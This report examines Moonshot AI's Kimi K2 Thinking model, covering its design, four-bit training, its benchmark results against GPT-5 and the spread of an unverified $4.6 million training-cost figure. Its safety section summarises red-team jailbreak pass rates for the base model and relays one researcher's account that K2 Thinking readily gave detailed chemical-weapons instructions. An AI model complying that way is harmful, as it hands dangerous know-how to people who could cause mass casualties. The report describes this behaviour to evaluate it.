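# Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and the dispute over its training cost

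## What Moonshot released and how the model works

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Moonshot built it to work as an agent that can search the web, run code and continue for hundreds of steps without human help. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, but Moonshot has not disclosed its training data. Two claims drew attention to the release. Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reported higher scores than OpenAI's GPT-5 on some agentic benchmarks, which test how well a model uses tools over many steps. CNBC reported, from one unnamed source, that the model had cost $4.6 million to train.

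Yang Zhilin, a former researcher at Meta AI and Google Brain, founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023, according to Data Phoenix's *Moonshot AI raises $2B as demand for open AI models keeps increasing*. The company has grown quickly since K2 Thinking came out. Gordon (2026) wrote in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* that by July 2026 Moonshot was close to finishing a funding round at a valuation of just over $30 billion and was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong.

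### Licence, context and prices

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a modified version of the MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, Moonshot added one condition, that a company whose commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users, or earns more than $20 million a month, must prominently display the Kimi K2 name. Companies above those thresholds can still use the model for free, so DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* overstates the condition by presenting the thresholds as a limit on free commercial use. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, called the licence "not quite open source" because of the added condition.

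The model reads and writes only text. It can take into account up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its context window. Moonshot also sells access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. At release, the standard service cost $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and a faster "turbo" service cost $1.15 and $8.00. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025) reports measured speeds of about 8 output tokens per second on the standard service and about 50 on turbo. At those rates, generating 50,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 13 cents and take an hour and three quarters on the standard service, or cost 40 cents and take 17 minutes on turbo.

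### The base model

K2 Thinking is the reasoning version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 and documented in the Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but only 32.6 billion are active, or used, in processing any one token. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which 60 of the network's 61 layers each contain 384 separate sub-networks, or "experts". Each of these layers picks eight of the 384 for every token, and the eight can differ from one token to the next. One further shared expert in each layer processes all tokens.

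Computation grows with the number of active parameters, so a mixture of experts can be very large and still take relatively little computation to train. To choose the ratio of total experts to those each token uses, the Kimi Team ran small experiments in which they held the number of active parameters fixed and added more experts. A model with a ratio of 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same prediction error as one with a ratio of 48, which K2 uses. The higher ratio requires more memory and engineering, since all of the trillion parameters must be available although each token uses about 3 per cent of them.

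K2 otherwise follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier Chinese model, with one change that matters for agents. The team halved the number of attention heads, the components that relate each token to the text before it, from 128 to 64. At a context of 128,000 tokens, keeping 128 heads would have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83 per cent and reduced prediction error by 0.5 to 1.2 per cent.

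Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict text. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and reference material, using a cluster of Nvidia H800 chips. Some of this text was synthetic, produced by having a language model rewrite good passages in different styles so that K2 would see the same facts more than once without memorising the same sentences. In a trial on an early version of K2, training once on ten rewrites gave a score of 28.9 per cent on a factual quiz, against 23.8 per cent for training ten times on the original text. Producing the rewrites also takes computing, which a count of K2's own training tokens doesn't include.

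Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. For K2, the team collected more than 3,000 real software tools and invented over 20,000 more, then generated practice tasks in which simulated users made requests and a simulator returned the tools' results. Another model graded each attempt against a checklist, and the team trained K2 on the successes. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, K2 produced several answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Where possible, the score was based on an objective check, such as whether a program passed its tests.

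K2 Thinking adds further post-training to this. Artificial Analysis found that it has the same architecture and parameter count as K2 Instruct, the earlier assistant version, and noted that Moonshot's announcement mentions only post-training. Moonshot has not disclosed the specific methods and datasets. When the Kimi Team trained K2, they set a token budget for each answer and penalised answers that exceeded it. For K2 Thinking, by contrast, the developers wrote in Moonshot AI's *Kimi Founder's AMA Recap*, a summary of a Reddit Q&A, that their training "favors relatively more thinking tokens".

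### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act for it. The sample code in Moonshot AI's model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights, shows how this works. A developer sends the model a question and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model writes out its reasoning, then either answers or makes a tool call, a structured request such as "get_weather" with the input "Beijing". The developer's program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then reasons about the result and may change its plan before making another call. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

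Each round resends everything that came before, so the number of input tokens grows quickly. Moonshot offsets some of the cost by charging a lower price, $0.15 per million tokens, for input that its servers have already processed.

K2 Thinking alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while many earlier reasoning models finished thinking before they acted. In Moonshot's showcase example, it solved a doctoral-level probability problem through 23 such rounds. Alternating helps with a problem like that because a calculation in the fifth round can reveal a mistake in the second, and the model can then drop that approach before building on it. In the Reddit session, the developers named this pattern as one of the hardest things to get working.

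Moonshot puts the model's limit at 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls and says earlier models degrade after 30 to 50, but it published no measurements for that comparison. The upper figure matches the 300-step cap in Moonshot's own search tests, which allowed up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning per step. A run that used the full allowance would produce 7.2 million tokens, 28 times what the context window holds.

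When tool results pushed the accumulated text past 256,000 tokens, the test software made room by hiding all previous tool outputs from the model. This simple method frees a lot of space, because web pages and program output are usually the bulkiest part of the record. But if the model had not copied a detail from a page into its own reasoning, it would have to fetch the page again. Because the hiding happens in the software around the model, anyone who downloads the weights has to build an equivalent before they can expect the same results on long tasks. Moonshot also gave the chat mode on its website fewer tools and fewer rounds of tool use, and warned that it might not reproduce the published scores.

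Heavy Mode uses about eight times as much computation as a normal answer. It makes eight attempts at a question in parallel, and the model then reviews all eight outputs and composes a final answer from them. An error in one or two attempts can be outvoted or corrected during the review, but an error common to all eight will probably survive.

### Four-bit weights

Moonshot also changed how it stores the model's weights. K2 Instruct used 8 bits per weight, while K2 Thinking stores most of its weights in INT4, a format in which each weight is a 4-bit integer and a group of weights shares one scale. The software recovers a weight by multiplying its integer by the scale.

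For example, suppose four weights of 0.31, −0.70, 0.12 and 0.04 are stored as integers from −7 to 7. The weight with the largest magnitude sets the scale at 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing each weight by 0.1 and rounding gives 3, −7, 1 and 0, which the software later converts back to 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0. The first three weights stay close to their original values, but the fourth becomes zero.

The simplest approach is to train a model at full precision and round at the end. Moonshot argues that this often makes reasoning models much less accurate because they write so much. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so if a rounding error makes the model choose a wrong token, everything afterwards builds on the mistake. As an illustration, if rounding caused one damaging error per 100,000 tokens, a 500-token answer would go wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, and a 50,000-token chain of reasoning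 39 per cent of the time.

Experiments support this only in part. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) addresses the same concern about accumulating errors, but reports that rounding the weights to 4 bits after training lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 1 per cent or less. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) also reports little change at 4 bits, but real damage at 3. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), Lian, Krichene and colleagues found that none of four INT4 methods lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on reasoning tasks by more than 0.7 points, but the chains of reasoning grew by between 4 and 43 per cent, which offsets some of the time saved. The 43 per cent increase came from the crudest method, rounding to the nearest integer, which also cut a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 72.5 to 61.2.

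Moonshot's premise therefore holds for crude rounding and for rounding to fewer than 4 bits, but it looks overstated for careful 4-bit methods. Larger models tolerated rounding better in these studies, but none of these results comes from a trillion-parameter model making hundreds of tool calls, so they do not show whether Moonshot could have skipped the extra work.

That extra work is quantization-aware training (QAT), which Moonshot applied during post-training. The company gave few details, but outside developers rebuilt the method and explained it in LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026). The training system keeps a master copy of every weight in a 16-bit format. Each time it runs the model, it rounds the weights to 4-bit values and converts them back to 16 bits, so the model's output reflects the rounding errors. Training then adjusts the master copy to reduce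 the resulting mistakes.

Training works by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. Rounding interferes with this because a small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the weight would never move. The standard remedy, the straight-through estimator, uses the rounded value when running the model but treats the derivative of the rounding step as 1 when calculating the updates. Small updates can then add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. In the example above, the weight 0.04 rounds to 0. If training raises the master copy by 0.004 three times, it reaches 0.052, which rounds to 1 and reads back as 0.1.

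LMSYS tested each half of the method without the other. When it generated text with 4-bit weights but did not simulate rounding in training, the mismatch between the training and generation systems grew as training went on. The reverse combination also did badly, because the weights had adapted to a rounding error that was no longer there. With both halves in use, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems followed almost the same path as with 16-bit weights, including when K2 Thinking itself was the starting model. *ReQAT* (2026) describes a related method that uses 4-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers and also matched 16-bit training on reasoning tasks.

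This makes Moonshot's claim that its INT4 version is "lossless" plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it directly. Moonshot published all its benchmark results at INT4 and gave no 16-bit scores. The released files contain only the rounded weights, and converting them to a higher precision does not restore what the rounding removed. LMSYS started from the same files, so its experiment could not detect any earlier loss.

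### File size and speed

Moonshot quantized only the routed experts. It did not explain why, but one reason may be that they contain nearly 99 per cent of the model's weights. Based on the dimensions in the model card, each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million weights, and each of 60 layers has 384 experts, for a total of 1.015 trillion weights. Quantizing the remaining parts, such as the attention heads and the shared experts, would save less than 20 GB. Those parts also process every token, so errors in them would affect all of the model's output.

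The file size confirms this. The model card does not state how many weights share a scale, but a reply in ChuckMcSneed's Hugging Face discussion *Q4_0=INT4?* gives 32 weights per 16-bit scale. The configuration file of the successor model K2.5 on Hugging Face has the same group size. K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters, and the eight experts chosen in each layer together hold 21.1 billion of them, so the unquantized part can be estimated at about 11.5 billion.

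| Part | Count | Bytes each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert weights | 1,014.7 billion | 0.5 | 507.3 GB |
| Scales, one per 32 weights | 31.7 billion | 2 | 63.4 GB |
| All other weights | 11.5 billion | 2 | 22.9 GB |
| Total | | | 593.6 GB |

The actual download is 594 GB, against 1.03 TB for K2. Groups of 128, another common size, would have given about 546 GB. (The weights in this sum come to 1.03 trillion, slightly under the 1.04 trillion in the Kimi Team's report.)

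Moonshot also claims that INT4 roughly doubles the speed of text generation, but doesn't name the baseline. When a server handles one request at a time, it spends much of its time reading the active weights from memory. Those take 65 GB at 16 bits and about 35 GB in K2 Thinking's mixed format, a ratio of 1.9, so the claim is consistent with a 16-bit baseline. K2 Instruct's active weights, at 8 bits, take about 33 GB, so by this rough estimate a single user would see no speedup over that model. LMSYS likewise found that INT4 and 8-bit weights ran at about the same speed on Nvidia's H-series chips, and that the large benefit came from fitting the whole model into one machine instead of two.

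Moonshot probably also chose integers because of those chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate directly with FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, but older chips cannot, and Artificial Analysis suggested that INT4 was the better way to gain efficiency on them. The older chips also lack native INT4 arithmetic, so they unpack the integers to 16 bits before multiplying, but fast, well-tested software for this already existed. Moonshot later switched to a 4-bit floating-point format for its larger K3 model of July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*.

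### Safety information

Moonshot reported no safety testing when it released K2 Thinking. The announcement and model card cover benchmark scores, speed and deployment, but not how often the model refuses harmful requests or how easily a user can get it to comply with them anyway.

The company had reported more safety testing for the base model four months earlier. The Kimi Team's report on K2 describes simulated attacks covering crime, privacy, misinformation and other areas, and compares the model with three other open-weight models. K2 Instruct passed every plain test in the crime category. It passed 58 per cent when an automated attacker kept rewording its request, and 56 per cent when the attacker escalated gradually over a conversation. The tests used only three prompts per language for each combination of topic and attack, and they provide little evidence about K2 Thinking, which went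 through further post-training. The team remarked that the tests involving misuse of outside tools were better suited to agent models, a category that includes K2 Thinking.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated K2 Thinking's abilities, including hacking, and its political censorship. It found the model heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English, but its published evaluation has no results on refusals. In Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the researcher David Manheim reports that the model was very willing to give detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. His report is one person's experience rather than a systematic test, but a developer would want to rule out such behavior before releasing weights it cannot recall.

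In the Reddit session, the team half-jokingly raised the possibility of a closed model if models became more dangerous. Moonshot has so far kept its models' weights open, including those of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Willison (2026) noted in *13 posts tagged “kimi”* when they were released.

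## Whether K2 Thinking beat GPT-5

By Moonshot's own measurements, K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on most tests that require many steps of tool use and lost to it on most of the others. Outside evaluators ran a different mix of tests and found K2 Thinking ahead much less often.

### Moonshot's scores

Moonshot AI led its announcement with three results. Using a search engine, a web browser and a code interpreter, K2 Thinking scored 44.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has thousands of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. It scored 60.2 per cent on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are on the web but hard to find, and on which people scored 29.2 per cent. It scored 71.3 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix a described bug in a real software project so that the project's tests pass. That benchmark has 500 tasks, all in Python, according to *Evaluating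 AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit.

The model card compares K2 Thinking with GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, in 27 rows. K2 Thinking led in 11 of them, GPT-5 led in 15, and both scored 100 per cent in the remaining one. Most of K2 Thinking's leads came in the ten rows where a model has to search, browse or work on code over many steps:

| Benchmark | Task | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Source of GPT-5's score |
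|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, text questions | Expert questions, with tools | 44.9 | 41.7 | Moonshot's test |
| BrowseComp | Hard web searches | 60.2 | 54.9 | Published |
| BrowseComp-ZH | The same in Chinese | 62.3 | 63.0 | Moonshot's test |
| Seal-0 | Questions with conflicting search results | 56.3 | 51.4 | Moonshot's test |
| FinSearchComp-T3 | Financial research | 47.4 | 48.5 | Moonshot's test |
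| Frames | Questions that combine several pages | 87.0 | 86.0 | Moonshot's test |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in Python projects | 71.3 | 74.9 | Published |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Bugs in other languages | 61.1 | 55.3 | Moonshot's test |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Bugs in other languages | 41.9 | 39.3 | Moonshot's test |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a command line | 47.1 | 43.8 | Published |

K2 Thinking led in seven of the ten comparisons, by between 1.0 and 5.8 points. In five of those seven, Moonshot AI measured GPT-5's score itself because it could find no public one. A developer has little reason to get the best out of a rival's model, but some evidence suggests that Moonshot tested GPT-5 fairly. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the benchmark's creators had reported 65.6 per cent for GPT-5. Moonshot reran the test, got 76 per cent and published the higher score.

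GPT-5 did better than K2 Thinking on most tests of knowledge and on contest problems. It scored 67.2 against 58.0 on HealthBench, a medical test, and 56.2 against 48.7 on OJ-Bench, a set of competitive programming problems. The focus on GPT-5 also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, another American model in the same table. It beat K2 Thinking on all four coding tests above, including the three where K2 Thinking beat GPT-5.

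### The HLE comparison

K2 Thinking cannot read images, which some HLE questions contain, so Moonshot tested it only on the text questions. OpenAI's own score for GPT-5 with tools, 35.2 per cent, covers the full set and is 9.7 points below K2 Thinking's 44.9. For its comparison, Moonshot instead tested GPT-5 on the text questions, where K2 Thinking led by 3.2 points.

The switch to text questions probably explains only a small part of GPT-5's rise from 35.2 to 41.7 per cent. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 24.8 per cent on the full set and 26.3 on the text questions, a difference of 1.5 points, compared with 6.5 with tools. The rest may come from the tools and limits Moonshot used, since it says it tested GPT-5 under the same conditions as its own model. Either way, Moonshot chose the comparison that was less favourable to K2 Thinking.

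Moonshot was less careful with Heavy Mode, which combines eight attempts at each question. Its table lists K2 Thinking at 51.0 per cent and GPT-5 at 42.0, but the GPT-5 figure is OpenAI's official score for GPT-5 Pro, which Moonshot did not measure again. OpenAI's other official HLE scores are for the full set of questions. If this one is too, the nine-point lead is between scores on two different sets of questions.

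A model that can search the web might find the test's answers there. Moonshot AI warned that this could happen through Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, and blocked the site during testing. With the site open, K2 Thinking scored 51.3 per cent, 6.4 points higher than with it blocked. Some of that gain could come from legitimate reference material, but it is twice the model's lead over GPT-5, so a modest leak would be enough to change which model scored higher. Blocking Hugging Face also doesn't prevent the model from finding copies of the questions on other sites.

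Mowshowitz was skeptical of the 44.9 per cent because an outside leaderboard gave the model 23.9, but the two numbers don't conflict, since 23.9 is also Moonshot's own score without tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 22.3 per cent without tools, the best result for any open-weight model but lower than those of GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Neither Artificial Analysis nor the US government's CAISI repeated the test with tools, so only Moonshot's own results support the 3.2-point lead.

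### Hundreds of tool calls

The HLE result cannot support Moonshot's claim of 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls, because Moonshot limited those runs to 120 steps. Its search tests allowed 300 steps, but the limit does not show how many steps the model used. The BrowseComp score would still have been 60.2 per cent if nearly all the correct answers had come within 50 calls. Checking the claim would require knowing how many calls each run made and how often the longest runs succeeded, and Moonshot published neither.

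Access to tools raised the model's HLE score from 23.9 to 44.9 per cent. People using the chat mode on kimi.com could miss a good part of that gain, because it has fewer tools and allows fewer rounds of tool calls.

The closest thing to an independent test of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how well AI agents work on their own. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks. It then has the AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long people took. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

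K2 Thinking's horizon was 58 minutes, compared with about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 45 minutes for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. K2 Thinking was about level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months earlier. At an 80 per cent chance of success, the horizon was 12 minutes for K2 Thinking and 27 minutes for GPT-5.

This is strong evidence that K2 Thinking was behind GPT-5 on long software tasks, but it doesn't directly test the claim about tool calls. METR stresses that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish an hour-long task in a few dozen calls or fail it after several hundred. METR also ran the model through an outside host, Novita AI. Its tasks involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, while Moonshot allowed its longest runs on web searches. K2 Thinking may still hold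 up unusually well over a long search, but no outside evaluator named here has published a success rate for runs of 200 calls or more.

### Artificial Analysis: close to GPT-5 overall

Artificial Analysis ran ten benchmarks itself and combined them into an index. K2 Thinking scored 67, the highest of any open-weight model at the time and behind only GPT-5 among closed models. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5 was one point ahead. The Chinese model MiniMax-M2 and gpt-oss-120b both scored 61, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 57.

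The model's best result was 93 per cent on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which it plays a customer service agent for a phone company and uses tools to solve a simulated customer's problem. No model tested by Artificial Analysis had scored higher. This supports Moonshot's claim that the model is strong at tool use, though Mowshowitz cautioned that people tend to judge open models by their best benchmark.

Most of the index, however, does not test agents. Only τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, require a model to act through tools. K2 Thinking came sixth on Terminal-Bench Hard, second on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems, and seventh on SciCode, which covers scientific programming. Among open-weight models, it came first or joint first on all three coding tests. Its overall score, one point below GPT-5's, is therefore compatible with the much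 larger gap METR found, since the two organisations mostly tested different things.

### CAISI: the best Chinese model, behind the American ones

CAISI tested K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks in November 2025. It concluded that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but lagged behind leading American models, including older ones such as GPT-5.

| Benchmark | Subject | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
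|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known security flaws | 50.5 | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 40.0 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 56.2 | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 83.2 | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
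| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 84.3 | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat K2 Thinking on every test except SMT 2025, where K2 Thinking led by 1.3 points. The gaps were small on questions that a model answers from memory and large on the two hacking tests, where GPT-5 led by 15 and 33 points. K2 Thinking also lost to gpt-oss on Cybench. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which is right for most of the tests, but the gain on CVE-Bench was nearly 14 points.

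CAISI judged K2 Thinking more harshly than Artificial Analysis did, partly because it tested hacking, where the model was weak, but not web search or customer service, where the model was strong.

### Two scores on the same benchmark

CAISI measured K2 Thinking at 56.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while Moonshot reported 71.3. The difference, about 75 of the 500 tasks, is far too large to be chance, but both scores could still be correct because a score on an agentic benchmark depends on the software that runs the model, often called a scaffold, as well as on the model itself. The scaffold controls what instructions the model gets, which tools it has, how much of a file it sees at once and when it has to stop.

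Moonshot AI built its own scaffold from an existing one called SWE-agent. It limited how much text the command-line and editing tools could return, rewrote the instructions to suit the tasks, and averaged the results of five runs. In its May 2026 evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI said that its own SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. CAISI used a general-purpose agent for that evaluation, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens per task. If it set a similar limit for K2 Thinking, the model would have been more likely than most to run out of tokens because it writes so much.

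GPT-5 also scored lower in CAISI's test, at 63.0 per cent against the published 74.9, which would not be explained by Moonshot inflating its own result. GPT-5 fell by 11.9 points and K2 Thinking by 15.1, so most of the difference seems to come from CAISI's setup. The remaining 3.2 points might reflect a scaffold that suited Moonshot's model, a tight token budget or chance. On GPQA, which involves little or no scaffolding, K2 Thinking scored 83.8 per cent in CAISI's test and 84.5 in Moonshot's.

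GPT-5 scored higher than K2 Thinking on this benchmark in both sets of results, by 3.6 points in Moonshot's table and 6.8 in CAISI's. For someone choosing a model, that ranking is more reliable than either absolute score, which they would reproduce only with the same scaffold.

### Censorship and downloads

CAISI also asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured the share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agreed with. The share was about 26 per cent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7 per cent in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluation in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

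A month after release, K2 Thinking had 10 per cent as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5 per cent as many as gpt-oss. Its 594 GB of weights are too large for almost any personal computer, which helps to explain the gap with gpt-oss but not the gap with R1, which is about as large. Downloads also exclude people who used the model through Moonshot's website or API, so they are a poor measure of total use.

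### Tokens, speed and cost

K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, more than any model before it. That was about twice as many as GPT-5 and two and a half times as many as DeepSeek V3.2. On Moonshot's standard service, K2 Thinking still cost less to test than GPT-5 because its price per token was low. The whole set of tests cost $356 there, while *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* gives $913 for GPT-5 at high effort and $41 for DeepSeek V3.2.

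Running the tests on Moonshot's standard service cost less than with GPT-5 but took a long time because the service was so slow. The turbo service ran at a tolerable speed, but the same tests cost $1,172, or 28 per cent more than with GPT-5. Other companies could host the weights at their own prices and speeds.

Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* that users complained about long response times and about a gap between the model's rankings and their experience of using it. Mowshowitz collected similar reactions. One commentator called the model "token-hungry, slow-ish, and sometimes rough around the edges", but still put it in the same league as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another, who did not use it for mathematics or code, found it clearly worse than GPT-5, though by a fairly small margin. Lech Mazur, who runs his own benchmarks,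 reported that on many word-puzzle questions the model got stuck in loops of reasoning and never answered.

Yang Zhilin replied in the Reddit session that Moonshot was prioritizing absolute performance for now, and that later versions would improve token efficiency and consistency. The Artificial Analysis measurements support the complaints about length and speed, and Yang effectively admitted that Moonshot accepted these drawbacks to get higher scores. His reply does less to address the complaint about rankings. Anecdotes can't settle that complaint, but METR's and CAISI's results on programming tasks also support it.

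Vals AI, a company that evaluates models on professional work, also found K2 Thinking slow in later tests. Its *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports an average of 726 seconds per test and an accuracy of 51 per cent on the company's index, where the model ranked 26th of 34. Many of the competing models were newer by then. The settings may also have lowered K2 Thinking's score, because Vals AI limited output to 32,000 tokens, while Moonshot had allowed at least 96,000 tokens of reasoning on its mathematics and science tests.

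### Later Kimi models

Moonshot has since replaced K2 Thinking several times. K2.5 added image input and was trained to divide a task among several agents, according to Willison, and K2.6 followed it. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 Thinking API 服务商基准测试与分析* listed K2 Thinking as deprecated, with three companies still offering it. The much larger Kimi K3, released in July, scored 1543 on a rating of office work in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), against 816 for K2.6 and 1574 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 was weaker at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis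 index in October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It is still wordy, using 150 million tokens on the current version of the index against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

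## Where the $4.6 million figure came from and how people read it

The $4.6 million figure comes from one unnamed person, so the evidence for it is much weaker than for the benchmark scores. CNBC, an American business news channel, published it on 6 November 2025, the day Moonshot released the model, and attributed it to "a source familiar with the matter". CNBC also warned that it was "unable to independently verify the DeepSeek or Kimi figures", which Willison quoted in his post the same day. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had said that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million.

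The sentence Willison quoted gives the cost of training "the Kimi K2 Thinking model" and no further detail. K2 Thinking is the base model K2 plus more post-training, so the figure might cover both or only the additional post-training. It might include salaries, data and experiments, or only the chips for one run. Much of the later argument is about which of these costs the figure covers.

### How the caveat fell away

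Within a day, other outlets were repeating the number with less caution. On 7 November, SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025) mentioned CNBC's source but left out the warning that CNBC had not verified the number. It later referred to "Moonshot's figures", although the cost had not come from Moonshot, and then to the model's "low training cost" as fact. ARY News' *Moonshot debuts Kimi K2 Thinking, Claims to surpass GPT-5 in agentic AI* credited the sum to "various tech sources", but CNBC had cited only one anonymous source. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* gave the cost "according to CNBC", which readers could easily take to mean that CNBC had established it.

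The South China Morning Post also left out the unnamed source and the warning in a story that The Star republished as *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate*. It noted that Moonshot had not commented on the cost. It also reported that the model became more popular after CNBC's report, so the figure helped make K2 Thinking known.

A few writers were more careful. The Decoder kept the word "reportedly" and the unnamed source, and *China's Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5* (zhangxinyue, 2025) called the figure a rumour. But The Decoder gave the figure as the cost of "the Kimi K2 model", as did the headline of Lv's article, while CNBC had written about K2 Thinking. The difference matters because K2's cost would include pre-training, while K2 Thinking's might not.

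None of these outlets described a source that readers could distinguish from CNBC's, so their reports can't be counted as independent evidence for the figure.

### An unsigned comment from the "Kimi Team"

Moonshot may have publicly confirmed the figure in one comment on Product Hunt, a site where people present new products. The comment opens "Hello from Kimi Team!" and describes K2 Thinking as "trained for $4.6M, 4x cheaper than peers". It counts as confirmation if a Moonshot employee wrote it from inside knowledge.

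It is not clear who wrote the comment, which carries the Kimi product's badge but no author's name or date. Product Hunt's *Kimi AI* page lists three people as the product's makers, but nothing connects any of them to the comment. Hunted.space, which records Product Hunt launches, names Zac Zuo as the user who submitted the model, but doesn't name the comment's author. It dates the launch to 7 November, the day after CNBC's report. The commenter could therefore have copied the figure from the news, so the comment is not evidence for or against it.

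### A second "DeepSeek moment"

Many commentators read the figure as a sign that a company no longer needs a vast budget to come close to the best models. They compared K2 Thinking with R1, DeepSeek's low-cost reasoning model, whose release in January 2025 shook confidence in America's lead in AI. In *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2025) wrote that Moonshot's model "was developed at a fraction of the cost". Zhang Yi, chief analyst at the consultancy iiMedia, told the South China Morning Post that there was a "cliff-like drop" in the training costs of Chinese models, which he credited to better architectures, training techniques and data. Some investors went further, and Deep News' *Yang Zhilin Responds* (2025) reported a debate over whether closed-model companies still deserved their valuations.

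Several articles put the $4.6 million figure next to a question from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face: "Is this another DeepSeek moment?" Unlike some who mentioned DeepSeek, Wolf was talking about an open model passing a closed one, which would be just as notable if K2 Thinking had cost ten times as much.

*The Agent Has Landed*, an essay on a United Nations University website, makes the fullest case for reading the $4.6 million as a training cost. It compares the figure with estimates of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The essay concedes that the Kimi figure is unverified, and cites India Today for it rather than CNBC. It argues that the economic disruption would be real even if the number were off by a factor of two or three, and that this "proves that algorithmic efficiency can supplant brute-force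 capital".

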